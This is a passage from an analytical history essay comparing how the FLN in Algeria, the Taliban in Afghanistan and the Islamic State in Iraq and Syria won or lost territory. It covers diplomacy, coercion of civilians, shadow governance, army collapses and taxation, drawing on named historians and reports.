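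The FLN ran a similar system in France. Its collectors took monthly dues from most of the Algerian workers there, and French sympathisers carried the cash abroad in suitcases. These dues became the FLN's largest source of income. Some workers paid willingly and others out of fear, and the accounts would not show which. Either way, collecting from them every month while they lived among French police required an organisation that knew where they lived and worked.

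### The campaign abroad

The FLN's first proclamation, in November 1954, listed "the internationalization of the Algerian problem" among its aims. France replied that Algeria was a domestic matter. In April 1955 the Asian and African states meeting at Bandung in Indonesia endorsed Algeria's right to independence, and from that year the question came up regularly at the United Nations. The FLN timed its actions to coincide with UN debates, as when it called an eight-day general strike in Algiers in January 1957.

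French attempts to cut the FLN off from its foreign supporters drew other countries into the conflict. In October 1956 the French military forced down an airliner carrying Ahmed Ben Bella and other FLN leaders to Tunisia. On 8 February 1958 French aircraft bombed the Tunisian border village of Sakiet Sidi Youssef, in retaliation for attacks by FLN soldiers based nearby, and killed about seventy people. The United States and Britain offered to mediate between France and Tunisia. The French government, which needed American loans, was willing to cooperate, and in April the National Assembly brought it down.

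On 13 May 1958, settlers stormed the government building in Algiers as parliament prepared to install a prime minister they suspected of wanting to negotiate. Army officers joined them, took over Corsica and threatened to land paratroopers in Paris. Parliament turned to de Gaulle, the wartime leader, and gave him the power to write a new constitution. The officers believed he would keep Algeria French.

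Sakiet also helped to produce an Algerian government. Tunisia's president, Habib Bourguiba, feared that the war would spread to his country and pressed the FLN to soften its terms. According to the United States Army Special Operations Command, the FLN asked in return that Tunisia and Morocco recognise a provisional government. The FLN announced one in September 1958, with Ferhat Abbas as president, and 39 states eventually recognised it. Its ministers lived in Tunis and Cairo or were held in French prisons. Connelly considers this the first time a people declared independence while controlling none of the territory they claimed and won the recognition that finally made independence possible.

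### Why did France leave?

Connelly argues that the war's "most decisive struggles occurred in the international arena". His best evidence comes from the autumn of 1960. Connelly's article *Rethinking the Cold War and Decolonization* (2001) describes how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev embraced the FLN's foreign minister, Belkacem Krim, during a visit to the United Nations in October. Krim was playing on Western fears that Communist troops would enter the war. On 3 November the American secretary of state warned that the United States would not defend France at the UN unless de Gaulle declared himself ready to negotiate. The next day de Gaulle spoke on television of an "Algerian Algeria" with its own government and laws. On 15 November the Americans asked for a timetable, and the next day the French cabinet announced a referendum.

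He concedes that he cannot prove the Americans caused either step. Another difficulty is that French officials had blamed foreigners for the rebellion from its first days, before they knew who the rebels were, so their files would be full of worry about foreign opinion whether or not it was decisive. Connelly replies that officials acted on this belief, for example by timing their peace proposals to the annual UN debates. Reviewers have largely accepted that diplomacy mattered. Clancy-Smith (2012), in *The End of Empire and the Transnational System*, describes international visibility as a weapon that rivalled the guerrilla war.

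A second explanation gives more weight to ordinary Algerians. When de Gaulle toured the country in December 1960, settlers rioted against him. Thousands of Muslims then marched out of the poor quarters of Algiers and Oran with home-made flags, cheering for the provisional government, which had not expected the marches. The clashes killed 112 Muslims and eight Europeans. Officers who had been planning a coup abandoned the plan to deal with the crowds. For six years France had said that a handful of terrorists was intimidating a loyal population, and after the marches few people could believe it. At the UN, delegates from Mali and Togo, who usually voted with France, broke with it, and the General Assembly voted 63 to 8 to call for effective guarantees of self-determination.

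The marches help explain why de Gaulle stopped looking for somebody other than the FLN to run an Algerian state. He had already accepted such a state in principle in his speech a month before the marches, and by February his envoys were talking to the provisional government.

Other accounts stress de Gaulle's own choice. He had offered Algerians self-determination in September 1959, and he survived a settlers' revolt in January 1960, a putsch by four generals in April 1961 and several attempts on his life. A weaker leader might have fallen, as the governments before him had. But he gave up three conditions he had insisted on: a ceasefire before any talks, a say for other Algerian parties and French control of the oil-rich Sahara. The historian Julian Jackson, whom the French education ministry's site Éduscol quotes, thinks de Gaulle's success lay mostly in convincing the French public that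 he had been in charge of the process.

De Gaulle often talked about cost, telling reporters in April 1961 that Algeria cost France more than it brought in. He also doubted that France could absorb ten million Muslims as equal citizens, which keeping Algeria would eventually have required. The war tied down half a million troops, many of them conscripts, and parts of the army had twice turned against the state.

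The cost of the war was probably the main reason France left, and the other causes mattered largely because they raised it. Challe's offensives could reduce the number of guerrillas but could not end the expense, because the FLN still had an army in Tunisia, income collected in French factories and a seat at international conferences. France would have had to keep soldiers in Algeria indefinitely to hold down a population that, as the marches showed, wanted it gone.

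### What terrorism contributed

By the French count, the FLN killed about 2,800 European civilians and more than 16,000 Muslim civilians. It singled out most of the Muslim victims as suspected informers, officials or supporters of the MNA.

These attacks helped the FLN most when the French overreacted. Without the reprisals, the Philippeville massacre would have remained a local horror. In Algiers the bombs brought publicity, and David Galula, a French officer who served in the war, noted that a bomb in a café drew far more attention than an ambush in the mountains. The torture that followed did lasting damage to France's reputation at home and abroad. Bombing may also have kept the FLN in the public eye after its guerrilla units had shrunk. Bombings and assassinations in Algeria and France killed 133 people during the first round of the Evian talks alone, and Connelly calls them the FLN's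 most effective actions at the time. That would fit Fortna's argument that terrorism helps a group to last.

The bombing campaign also hurt the FLN badly. The FLN lost its organisation in the capital, and its leaders were driven out of the country. The campaign convinced settlers that they could not live under Muslim rule, which made any compromise harder. France fought on for five years after the paratroopers broke the bomb network. Much of what moved opinion in those years (the strike, the bombing of Sakiet, the marches of December 1960) involved no FLN terrorism.

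A second terrorist campaign in the same war failed completely. In 1961 settlers and renegade officers formed the Secret Army Organisation, or OAS, to stop the French withdrawal. It killed 553 people in February 1962 alone, many of them Muslims chosen at random. The OAS had skilled soldiers, plenty of explosives and the sympathy of most settlers. But it represented only about a tenth of the population, no foreign state would back it, and its attacks turned the French public against its cause. It also helped wreck the guarantees for settlers that French negotiators had won at Evian, and most of the million settlers fled within months.

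### The army that had waited outside

France and the FLN signed a ceasefire on 18 March 1962, which left open who would govern. Foreign states recognized the FLN's provisional government, and it had negotiated the peace, but it had no army that would obey it. *Les wilayas dans la crise du FLN de l'été 1962* points out that the Evian agreement gave formal authority during the transition to a separate executive appointed by both sides, so the provisional government had no offices to occupy either.

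Colonel Houari Boumediene's army was camped along the Tunisian and Moroccan borders, fresh and well armed, because French fences had kept most of it out of the war for four years. Time's *Algeria No Elections* put his force at 45,000 that summer. Inside the country, the FLN had six *wilayas*, or military districts, each of which obeyed its own chief. Together they had an estimated 60,000 guerrillas, at least four times Connelly's figure for the previous year. Many had joined after the ceasefire, when it was safe.

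Boumediene needed a politician with a famous name. In late 1961 he sent a young officer, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, to sound out the FLN leaders in French custody, and Ben Bella agreed to an alliance. At a meeting of the FLN's council in Tripoli in May and June 1962, Ben Bella's supporters turned against the provisional government, which dismissed Boumediene at the end of June. He told his troops to ignore the order, and on 3 July, the day France recognised Algeria's independence, they began crossing the border.

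Ben Bella set up his headquarters at Tlemcen, near Morocco, and named a seven-man political bureau to replace the provisional government. He took over in Algiers in early August with the support of most of the district chiefs. They withdrew it when he told them to move their men into barracks and stop collecting taxes and requisitioning buildings, which meant giving up the local power they had won in the war. Boumediene's troops then fought their way to the capital. Perhaps a thousand people died before the army entered Algiers on 9 September. More might have died if civilians had not stood between the two sides, shouting that seven years of war were enough.

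According to Time's *Algeria The One Day War*, barely 500 people came to hear Ben Bella's victory speech. He became prime minister later that month, and Boumediene removed him in a coup in 1965. More than half a century later, demonstrators were still complaining that the army had confiscated power in the summer of 1962, according to Orient XXI's *Origins of Military Power in Algeria*. The guerrillas who did most of the fighting, the crowds of December 1960 and the diplomats in Tunis had all helped to make France leave, but none of them could stop 45,000 organised soldiers.

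### Was it only decolonisation?

One could object that Algeria would have become independent anyway. European empires were breaking up, and most of France's colonies south of the Sahara became independent in 1960 with little fighting. RAND classes the war as one that France fought against the tide of history. If independence was coming anyway, the FLN's methods explain very little of the outcome, and groups that fight a government on its own soil can learn nothing from them.

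The French saw Algeria as different from their other colonies. In 1954 Prime Minister Pierre Mendès-France gave up Indochina and promised Tunisia self-government, but he told parliament that Algeria's secession was inconceivable. An interview in Meduza's *Productive forgetting* (2023) describes independence as unthinkable to most people in France until 1961. The war also sped up the decolonization that supposedly made it unnecessary. France let Morocco and Tunisia go in 1956 largely to concentrate on Algeria, and Connelly thinks the war hastened independence further south. Some form of Algerian independence was probably coming, but it need not have come in 1962 or under the FLN. The FLN's elimination of its rivals and the frontier army's survival decided who took over the state, and neither depended on the opponent being a colonial power.

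The objection is much stronger when applied to how the FLN won. The FLN coerced a government that could survive defeat, without ever displacing the French army. Merari expects terrorism to have its best chance in that situation. De Gaulle gave up Algeria and went on governing France for almost seven more years, whereas a ruler whose enemies want his own capital cannot give in to them and stay in power.

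## How did the Taliban take Afghanistan twice?

The Taliban wanted Kabul itself, which meant displacing their opponents, and they took the city in 1996 and again in 2021. In both campaigns many of their enemies surrendered, changed sides or went home, and there was no final battle for Kabul. The first conquest took about two years, but the second took almost twenty because the United States was fighting on the other side.

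### The first conquest, 1994 to 1996

Afghanistan had no working government when the Taliban began. The Soviet-backed president, Mohammad Najibullah, fell in April 1992, and the mujahideen parties that had fought the Soviet army then fought each other for Kabul. Around Kandahar, in the south, local commanders blocked the roads, demanded tolls from every passing truck, and robbed and kidnapped people at will. In 1994 a group of village clerics and religious students, many of them veterans of the Soviet war, took up arms against these commanders under Mullah Mohammad Omar. The name *Taliban* means "students".

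The Taliban offered open roads, an end to robbery and quick judgments under Islamic law. They also disarmed everyone else in the places they took. A trader who had been paying at one checkpoint after another could prefer their rule without sharing their view of religion.

Pakistan wanted a friendly government in Kabul and a safe trade route to Central Asia. In October 1994 the Taliban seized the border town of Spin Boldak and a large arms depot nearby, and in November they freed a Pakistani convoy that commanders had stopped near Kandahar. Within days they took Kandahar, largely because its strongest commander chose not to fight. Thousands of students from religious schools in Pakistan joined them over the following months. Pakistan gave them fuel, weapons and advice, though its officials denied arming them. Historians still disagree about whether Pakistan built the movement or adopted one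 that was already winning.

Other commanders could now hand over their weapons and go home, bring their men over to the Taliban, or fight a force that seemed to be winning everywhere. Many disarmed or joined the Taliban, some of them for money. By February 1995 the Taliban had reached the edge of Kabul.

The Taliban did less well against an organised army. Ahmad Shah Massoud, the government's main commander, drove them back from Kabul in March 1995. They fired rockets into the city for more than a year, killing many civilians, but Massoud held it until September 1996. By then the governor of Jalalabad had fled and the Taliban were closing in from the east. Massoud withdrew to save his troops, and the Taliban entered Kabul that night.

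Such bargains could also fail. In 1997 a general let the Taliban into the northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif, but when they started disarming the residents, the residents revolted and killed hundreds of Taliban fighters. The Taliban took the city by force the next year. Massoud held out in the north-east. Only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognised the Taliban government.

### Defeat and return

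The Taliban lost power in 2001. After the attacks of 11 September, American aircraft bombed their front lines, Massoud's old allies advanced, and commanders changed sides, as they had when the Taliban took power. Kabul fell in November and Kandahar in December. Taliban leaders fled to Pakistan and began to regroup there in 2002 and 2003.

The best account of what the Taliban built next is Ashley Jackson's *Life under the Taliban shadow government* (2018). It draws on interviews with 162 people, divided fairly evenly between Taliban members, civilians, and a third group of government employees and aid workers. Only a tenth of the interviewees were women. The research concentrated on areas where the Taliban were already well established, so it describes their rule where it worked best.

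Taliban officials told Jackson that governing commissions existed by 2003, but she doubts that they did much before 2006. In those years fighters attacked schools, clinics and aid workers, which brought bad publicity and drove out services that villagers wanted. In 2006 the leaders issued a code of conduct with thirty rules. The 2009 and 2010 editions dropped the provisions recommending attacks on schools and teachers, and set out the duties of provincial and district governors. After 2010 a reinforced American army killed so many commanders that most of these shadow governors could not stay in their own provinces. They returned as foreign troops left, and by 2017 they could live in most of the country.

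### Courts, taxes and electricity bills

Judges were the first part of the Taliban's shadow administration to function. They appeared around 2006 and numbered about 500 by 2010. A former member of the Taliban leadership told Jackson that justice came first because the government was so corrupt that even people in government-held areas were bringing their disputes to the Taliban.

Someone with a land dispute would take a letter to the Taliban's district governor, who summoned the other party. A judge could arrive by motorbike within hours and settle the matter by evening. The loser could appeal to a provincial court and then to a supreme court in Pakistan, though few dared to. The rulings were less durable than admirers of Taliban justice suggest, because whoever lost a case often had it retried when control of the district changed hands. The Taliban knew how important documents were in these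 disputes, and stole land deeds and court records from government offices.

The government and foreign donors were already paying for schools and clinics, so the Taliban did not have to build their own. Taliban inspectors checked whether teachers and nurses came to work and had absentees' pay docked. In 2017 the Taliban pressed aid groups in at least fourteen provinces for better health care in Taliban areas, and clinics in Uruzgan stayed shut for three months while the two sides negotiated. Villagers got better-run clinics, and the Taliban could take credit for them at little cost.

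The Taliban taxed harvests and businesses at about 10 percent, including in parts of Kabul. In at least seven provinces they also collected most of the payments for the state company's electricity, partly to look like a state themselves. Some of their bills looked almost exactly like the company's. They charged flat rates instead of reading the meters, and Jackson suspects that this lost them a good deal of money.

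NATO's figures for October 2017 put 56 per cent of districts under government control or influence, down from 72 per cent two years earlier, and only 14 per cent under the insurgents, with the rest contested. Jackson thinks maps of district control missed much of what was going on, because the Taliban usually began governing an area before their troops arrived. In some districts government police manned a checkpoint until about four in the afternoon, and Taliban fighters then took it over until morning.

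### Why did civilians comply?

Jackson found that most civilians were confused by or hostile to the question of whether they supported the Taliban or the government. They felt they had little choice, and most decided based on what was likely to keep them alive.

The Taliban made disobedience dangerous. In Kunduz, they broadcast the confessions of executed spies from mosques after Friday prayers. A man who missed prayers might have to stand in a cold river while his neighbours watched. In some areas, a man whose son served in the police had three days to bring him to the Taliban or the family had to leave and forfeit its land. Many people who couldn't bear these rules and could afford to leave moved to the cities, which left fewer opponents in the villages.

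But fear was not the only reason. The Taliban also settled people's disputes and, in the south, let them grow opium poppies. People could bargain too, because most fighters served near their homes and elders could talk to the local commander, who was often somebody's nephew or childhood friend. Jackson (2023), in *Everyday negotiations with the Taliban insurgency*, calls the Taliban's method "creeping coercion" and describes how communities quietly pushed back against it. The Taliban tolerated some of this because they needed people not to inform on them.

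Many Afghans supported the Taliban out of fear. Jackson's interviews show compliance rather than approval, but that compliance was enough for the Taliban to feed and hide an army.

### Two armies, on paper and in the field

The government looked much stronger than the Taliban. In August 2021, the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder reported that the government had more than 307,000 soldiers, police and intelligence staff. Jonathan Schroden, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, estimated that about 180,000 of them were available to fight on a given day. United Nations monitors thought the Taliban had 55,000 to 85,000 fighters.

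Even the lower government figure of 180,000 is misleading, because nearly half were police, most of them guarding fixed posts. That left about 96,000 soldiers, or between 1.1 and 1.7 for each Taliban fighter. The Taliban also had local militiamen, perhaps as many as the government had police.

Commanders in the Afghan government's forces kept "ghost soldiers", who did not exist, on the payroll and pocketed their wages. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the US watchdog the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, gives a best estimate of about $300 million a year spent on salaries for police whose existence nobody could verify. Many real soldiers had gone unpaid for months. By 2017, the army was losing about a third of its members every year, and poor leadership was one of the main causes.

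The government's great advantage was air power, which depended on foreigners. The Afghan air force had been on course to maintain its Soviet-designed helicopters without help by 2019. The Americans then began replacing them with Black Hawks, partly because sanctions and politics made Russian parts hard to get. The switch delayed self-sufficiency until 2030 at the earliest.

### From Doha to Kabul

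On 29 February 2020, the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha, Qatar. The Americans promised to withdraw all their troops and contractors. The Taliban promised not to attack them as they left, not to let others use Afghanistan to attack the United States, and to start talks with the Afghan government, which had no part in the negotiations. Under American pressure, the Afghan government then released 5,000 Taliban prisoners in exchange for 1,000 of its own people. Many of the freed Taliban went straight back to fighting. One resumed his post as Helmand's shadow deputy governor and led the assault on the provincial capital in July 2021.

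American air support dropped almost at once after the agreement. American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019, or about 620 a month, but somewhat more than 80 a month in the ten months after the agreement. Afghan commanders realised that the aircraft would now help only a post under direct attack, and that Taliban fighters could stop shooting and wait for the aircraft to leave. The Afghan army had also adopted what it called "active defence", which ruled out most offensives. Taliban fighters could therefore gather in large groups and move to the edges of the cities.

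President Ashraf Ghani did not believe that the Americans would really leave. Zan Times' *Six reasons why the Afghan government collapsed in 2021* (2022) reports that SIGAR put this first among the causes of the government's fall. Ghani had some grounds for his belief, since American forces had come back to rescue Kunduz in 2015 and Ghazni in 2018, and earlier plans to withdraw had not been carried out.

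On 14 April 2021 President Joe Biden announced that all American forces would leave by September. By June, three-quarters of the contractors who maintained the aircraft had left too. According to General Sami Sadat, who commanded the army in Helmand, 60 per cent of the Black Hawks were soon out of action.

This was disastrous for the outposts. The army and police were spread over thousands of small posts, and many could get supplies only by helicopter because the Taliban had cut the roads. American officers had urged Ghani for years to give up the weakest ones. He refused, since abandoning a post meant admitting that the government had lost the district. Taliban fighters surrounded the garrison in Jaghatu, in Ghazni province, for a week before attacking. By then the soldiers had no food and were drinking rainwater, and they held out for only an hour and a half.

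Taliban officials usually tried to negotiate first. They telephoned the commander, or sent village elders to tell him that no help was coming and that his men would live if they left their weapons. In Laghman province, elders negotiated over seven outposts for ten days, after which at least 120 soldiers and police walked to safety. Sometimes the Taliban also gave them 5,000 afghanis for the journey home. If the police in a district took the offer, the soldiers next to them feared that they had been betrayed and fled. The Taliban publicised each surrender on their media accounts, which made the next one easier to obtain.

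By 19 June the Taliban controlled 134 of the country's 407 districts and were fighting for another 178. The government had reinforced the south, the Taliban's homeland, but the Taliban concentrated first on the north, where their enemies had been strongest in the 1990s. They also seized border crossings, which deprived the government of customs revenue.

The first provincial capital, Zaranj, fell on 6 August. Within ten days the Taliban had taken 33 of the 34 provinces. On 15 August, with six of the army's seven corps dissolved or in Taliban hands, Ghani fled and Taliban fighters walked into the presidential palace. The corps in Helmand fought on for two more days. Panjshir, the last province, fell on 6 September.

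Some Afghan units fought until they ran out of ammunition, while others surrendered without firing a shot. A former deputy defence minister said that about 4,000 members of the Afghan forces died between 1 July and 15 August.

### Which explanation is best?

SIGAR named the withdrawal of American troops and contractors as the single most important cause of the Afghan army's collapse, according to the American broadcaster VOA. The timing supports this, because the Taliban had briefly taken cities before, and each time American aircraft had helped to drive them out. In 2021 American aircraft gave very little help, and the Taliban kept the cities they took.

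SIGAR's evidence has limits. The Pentagon and the State Department refused to answer most of its questions, so it relied heavily on interviews with former Afghan officials, who had strong reasons to blame the Americans or each other. Sadat, for example, said that 98 per cent of American strikes stopped overnight. Judging by the monthly figures, strikes fell by about 86 per cent, which is still a very large drop.

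The withdrawal also cannot explain why an army that had cost the United States nearly 90 billion dollars needed rescuing. Many people blame corruption, and it did weaken the army. Officers sold fuel and ammunition, some of it to the Taliban, and a former interior minister told SIGAR that nobody wanted to die for people who were robbing the country. SIGAR's final report (2026) counted at least 1,327 cases of waste, fraud and abuse in the American effort as a whole. But corruption was just as bad in 2010, when the government was in no danger of falling. The weakened army collapsed because of the withdrawal.

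Some attempts to fix corruption made the war harder to fight. After a fuel scandal, Ghani moved large military contracts to an office under his own control. In one period the defence ministry planned 108 contracts but awarded only 49, so food and fuel came late or not at all. In 2020 his government replaced about a hundred of the 364 district police chiefs with outsiders, many of them young officers from the special forces. Some of the dismissed chiefs were certainly corrupt, but they also knew the local families and could raise a militia, which their successors could not.

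Sanctuary in Pakistan best explains why the Taliban survived to win in 2021. Their leaders lived there, their highest court sat there, and for years their wounded recovered there. American and Afghan troops could beat the Taliban in a district, but they could not reach the people who would appoint the next shadow governor. But the sanctuary, like corruption, existed throughout the war, so it does not explain why the Taliban won when they did.

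The Taliban had strengths of their own. Recruits usually joined through relatives or friends and often fought beside their brothers and cousins. A resident of Badghis said the Taliban knew every route, while the soldiers came from other provinces. The Taliban had run courts and collected taxes for years, so they probably also knew which elder a police commander would listen to. The Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group whose fieldwork SIGAR used, concluded that most provinces fell through deals in which elders carried the messages.

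Soldiers in an isolated garrison surrender only if they think they will survive. The Taliban had made local truces for years, and men who had seen those truces hold had some reason to trust the Taliban's offer to spare them. That trust was sometimes misplaced. The United Nations recorded 160 extrajudicial killings of former soldiers and officials in the first ten months of Taliban rule.

The Taliban would probably not have taken Kabul in 2021 without the American withdrawal. But the government was already losing ground while American troops were still there, and it would have taken far longer to collapse if the Taliban had had to take every district by force. Najibullah's government, by comparison, lasted three years after the Soviet army left.

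### What did the bombings add?

The Taliban used hardly any suicide bombers in the 1990s and a great many after 2003, which is why Fortna classifies them differently in the two wars. Many of these bombers attacked convoys and police posts, which is guerrilla warfare. Others killed crowds of civilians. In January 2018 the Taliban blew up an ambulance packed with explosives on a busy street in Kabul, killing about a hundred people.

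Such attacks showed that the government could not protect its capital. They also gave the Taliban martyrs to publicise, including a son of the movement's leader, Haibatullah Akhundzada. There is much less evidence that the attacks won the Taliban any district or town. Former Taliban leaders told Jackson that the movement had gradually recognised that unrestrained violence would lose it popular support.

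The bombings may even have delayed the American departure. In September 2019 the two sides were close to a deal when a Taliban car bomb in Kabul killed an American soldier and eleven other people. President Donald Trump called off the talks, and the two sides did not sign until almost six months later. Years of bombing may also have helped to convince Americans that the war was hopeless, but American casualties, the cost and the steady loss of districts could have convinced them just as well.

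According to SIGAR, the Taliban promised verbally during the Doha talks not to attack major cities. After that, they claimed responsibility for few large bombings in Kabul and turned more to assassinating officials, pilots and journalists. They advanced faster in the last eighteen months of the war than at any time since the 1990s.

### How secure is Taliban rule in late 2026?

No rival comes close to threatening Kabul. Durham University's *Taliban claims five years of peace in Afghanistan* (2026) notes that Afghanistan has been at peace since 2022 by the measure of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a standard source on wars. It adds that the government's tight control of information makes this hard to check.

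Former soldiers and allies of Massoud's son formed the National Resistance Front, which claimed more than 3,000 fighters. By early 2023 SIGAR found signs of it in only four northern provinces. The Taliban also face the Islamic State's Afghan branch. The Centre on Armed Groups' *Shadow wars*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews with former members and sympathisers, describes how the branch lost key leaders and many fighters between 2021 and 2024 but survived as a scattered network that can still carry out attacks. These attacks can embarrass the Taliban, who boast of having brought peace, but the branch holds no towns from which to replace their government.

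In July 2025, Russia became the first country to recognise the Taliban government. China had accepted a Taliban ambassador the year before but had not recognised the government. Most other governments have withheld recognition, largely because of the Taliban's treatment of women and girls, but many still deal with the Taliban.

The Taliban collect taxes and customs duties much more thoroughly than Ghani's officials did. The revenue pays for the ministries and the police but falls far short of meeting the population's needs. Loyn (2024), in *Taliban Rule in Afghanistan*, reported that two-thirds of Afghans needed basic assistance and that foreign aid was doing little more than keeping them alive. The United States, long the largest donor, ended most of its aid in 2025. Loyn also described the rulers as coming from a single tribe. Ghani's opponents made a similar complaint about his appointments,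 and he lost allies over it when he needed them.

Pakistan was once the Taliban's patron, but the two are now openly hostile. Pakistan accuses the Taliban of sheltering the Pakistani Taliban, a separate movement fighting the Pakistani state, which the Taliban deny. In October 2025 the two countries' forces fought along the border until Qatar and Turkey arranged a ceasefire. The main crossings also closed to trade, which reduced the customs duties the Taliban rely on. Pakistan could also offer refuge to the Taliban's Afghan enemies, as it once did to the Taliban.

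## How did the Islamic State gain a territory and lose it?

The Islamic State took large parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014, governed millions of people through the government offices of the states it had beaten, and lost its last village there in March 2019. It had no refuge comparable to Pakistan, where the Taliban could retreat when they lost ground in Afghanistan.

### From near defeat to recovery

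The Islamic State began as al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch under Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian whose men bombed Shia crowds and shrines after the American invasion of 2003. Zarqawi wanted Shia militias to take revenge on Sunnis, who would then need his group's protection. The militias did take revenge, but his men also killed Sunni sheikhs who would not obey them, and from 2006 many tribes sided with the Americans. The United States paid about 100,000 mostly Sunni men to guard their own districts, a movement called the Awakening. In June 2010 the American commander in Iraq said that 34 of the group's top 42 leaders were dead or in custody.

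The survivors kept an underground network around Mosul, in northern Iraq, and Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi became their leader. The government of Nuri al-Maliki, Iraq's Shia prime minister, made their recovery easier by giving permanent jobs to only some of the Awakening's men and arresting others. The American troops who had worked with the Awakening left in December 2011. Meanwhile, al-Baghdadi's men assassinated Awakening leaders one by one. These assassinations probably helped the group more than its market bombs did, because they removed the people most able to organise Sunnis against it.

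The group also needed experienced fighters. In July 2012 al-Baghdadi announced a campaign to free prisoners, and a year later his men broke more than 500 inmates out of Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad.

Syria's civil war allowed the Islamic State to expand. In 2011 al-Baghdadi sent men there to found Jabhat al-Nusra, whose leader later broke with him and built HTS. In April 2013 al-Baghdadi began operating in Syria under his own group's name. His fighters took the city of Raqqa from other rebels, who had captured it from the government, and killed rebel commanders who opposed them.

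In Iraq, Sunnis protested throughout 2013 against mass arrests and their exclusion from power. Security forces killed dozens of people at a protest camp in Hawija in April and cleared another in Ramadi in December. Within days, the Islamic State and some armed tribesmen had taken Fallujah. *The financing of the 'Islamic State' in Iraq and Syria (ISIS)*, a study for the European Parliament (Levallois and Cousseran, 2017), cites findings that 60 per cent of Iraqi Sunnis distrusted the courts in 2013 and 80 per cent of Mosul's inhabitants felt unsafe in their own neighbourhoods. Officers from Saddam Hussein's disbanded army also joined the group, often without sharing its ideology at first.

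### Why did the Mosul garrison dissolve?

Before dawn on 6 June 2014, pickup trucks carrying up to four fighters each drove out of the desert into Mosul, a city of two million people. *How Mosul fell*, a Reuters investigation (Parker, Coles and Salman, 2014), reports that one attacker later told a friend they had hoped only to hold a neighbourhood for a few hours. The first wave numbered hundreds of fighters, and the total passed 2,000 over the next few days.

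On paper, Iraq had nearly 25,000 soldiers and police in the city. Local officials and officers told Parker and colleagues that at best 10,000 were there. That could still have meant nearly five defenders for each attacker, but few of them were where the attack came. The brigade in the first line of defence had about 500 men instead of 2,500, and only 40 soldiers guarded one of the main entrances to the city. Many of the missing men existed, unlike Afghanistan's "ghost soldiers", but they stayed at home and gave their officers half their pay. The army had also moved its tanks to Anbar province, where more than 6,000 soldiers had already died and 12,000 had deserted.

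The commanders made things worse. Maliki distrusted the Kurds and twice refused their offer to send troops. Two senior generals from Baghdad took charge on 7 June. The next day, they sacked a divisional commander in the middle of the battle, according to Reuters' *How Mosul fell* (2014). Mahdi Gharawi, the general responsible for the province, says the mass desertions began when the two generals left the western bank of the river and soldiers assumed their leaders had fled. Gharawi was facing a possible death sentence for losing the city, so he had reason to blame them, but a senior Iraqi officer supports his account.

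Many of the soldiers were Shia from the south with little reason to die for Mosul. Inter Press Service's *Mosul Refugees Victims of "Victory of the Revolution"* (2014) quotes one who asked why he should defend "a community that hates us". Gharawi's men had a reputation for extortion and killings, and some neighbourhoods supported the attackers. *Factors behind the fall of Mosul to ISIL (Daesh) in 2014* (Strachan, 2017) also lists the government's sectarian policies among the general causes.

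By 10 June the army had abandoned the city. Four Iraqi divisions collapsed as the fighters advanced to within 95 miles of Baghdad. On 29 June the group declared a caliphate, a single state that it said all Muslims had to obey.

### Governing with the old civil service

Weeks after the Islamic State captured Mosul, it used mosque loudspeakers to order public employees back to work. One man who said he had a bad back was told that fighters would come and break it. The New York Times' *The ISIS Files*, which draws on more than 15,000 pages of documents its reporters gathered in Iraq, describes how these employees kept repairing power lines and filling potholes under the group's rule.

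The group put its own officials over at least 14 departments, which it called *diwans*. Some were renamed ministries, such as agriculture and education, and others were new, including the *hisba*, or morality police, and a department for the spoils of war. Discipline became much harsher. A sanitation supervisor told The New York Times that under the Iraqi government he could only suspend a lazy worker for a day without pay, whereas the Islamic State could send the worker to prison. Residents who hated the group admitted that the streets were cleaner. Engineers improved the electricity supply in the town of Tel Kaif, but the caliphate struggled to power Mosul, according to the London Review of Books (2019).

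After 2003, the American occupation dismissed members of Saddam Hussein's party and crippled Iraq's ministries. The Islamic State, by contrast, kept most of the Sunni men who knew how the offices worked. Some of them even stayed on the payrolls of the governments it was fighting. Iraq kept paying state employees in Islamic State-held cities until the summer of 2015, and Syria kept paying teachers in the province of Deir az-Zor.

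The Islamic State also used Mosul's agriculture department to steal land from Shia, Christians and Yazidis, a religious minority it regarded as devil-worshippers. The department's staff listed the land and rented it to Sunni farmers. Those too poor to pay in advance could hand over a third of their harvest instead. The arrangement gave tenants a strong reason to hope that the owners would not return.

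The Islamic State published charters in Raqqa, Mosul and other cities, promising security, honest courts and public services in return for obedience and taxes. In *Perspectives on the rebel social contract*, Revkin and Ahram (2020) used the group's documents, social media posts and interviews with Syrians who had reached Turkey to examine whether civilians had accepted this bargain. Some people had used the system. In Deir az-Zor, a hundred residents signed a petition for an epileptic man sentenced to death for blasphemy, and the court came under pressure to reconsider. In al-Bab, officials executed one of their own traffic policemen after complaints that he was extorting drivers. A man from Aleppo said his cousin joined the group because its court had settled an aunt's decades-old land dispute so quickly, even though she lost.

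About half a million people fled Mosul as Islamic State fighters arrived. Thousands soon came back after hearing that the city was calm, and the group later stopped people from leaving, so the number who stayed is weak evidence of consent. Revkin and Ahram conclude that most compliance looked more like submission to force than agreement, and that support fell as the rules grew harsher and services broke down. Jackson found much the same under the Taliban.

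### What the caliphate earned and spent

Nobody counted the caliphate's inhabitants. Levallois and Cousseran give about eight million, *The IS Economy* about nine million in late 2014 and The New York Times 12 million. Population maps based on census and satellite data suggest that before the war only 2.8 to 5.3 million people lived in the areas where the group could collect taxes in 2015. Estimates of the caliphate's area vary too, because much of it was empty desert. The New York Times compares it to Britain, but the American-led coalition later said it had recovered about 110,000 square kilometres, roughly half Britain's size.

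In *Caliphate in Decline* (2017), the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation in London estimated the group's income at up to $1.9 billion in 2014 and at most $870 million in 2016. Looting supplied 52 per cent of that income in 2014 but only 20 per cent in 2015, according to NDTV's *The ISIS's business model is failing, study says*. The group could loot a bank vault's contents only once, so it had to keep conquering towns or find a steadier income.

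The Islamic State taxed almost everything. It could collect rent on a wheat field, a share of the harvest, road tolls, the profit from milling and a tax on the shop that sold the flour. It also made *zakat*, the charitable payment that Islam requires, a compulsory tax of 2.5 per cent on assets and up to 10 per cent on crops. Still, *It's not funded just by oil and looting* (Jaafar and Woertz, 2016) puts the taxes on wheat and barley at no more than $56 million in 2015, out of a total of about $1 billion.

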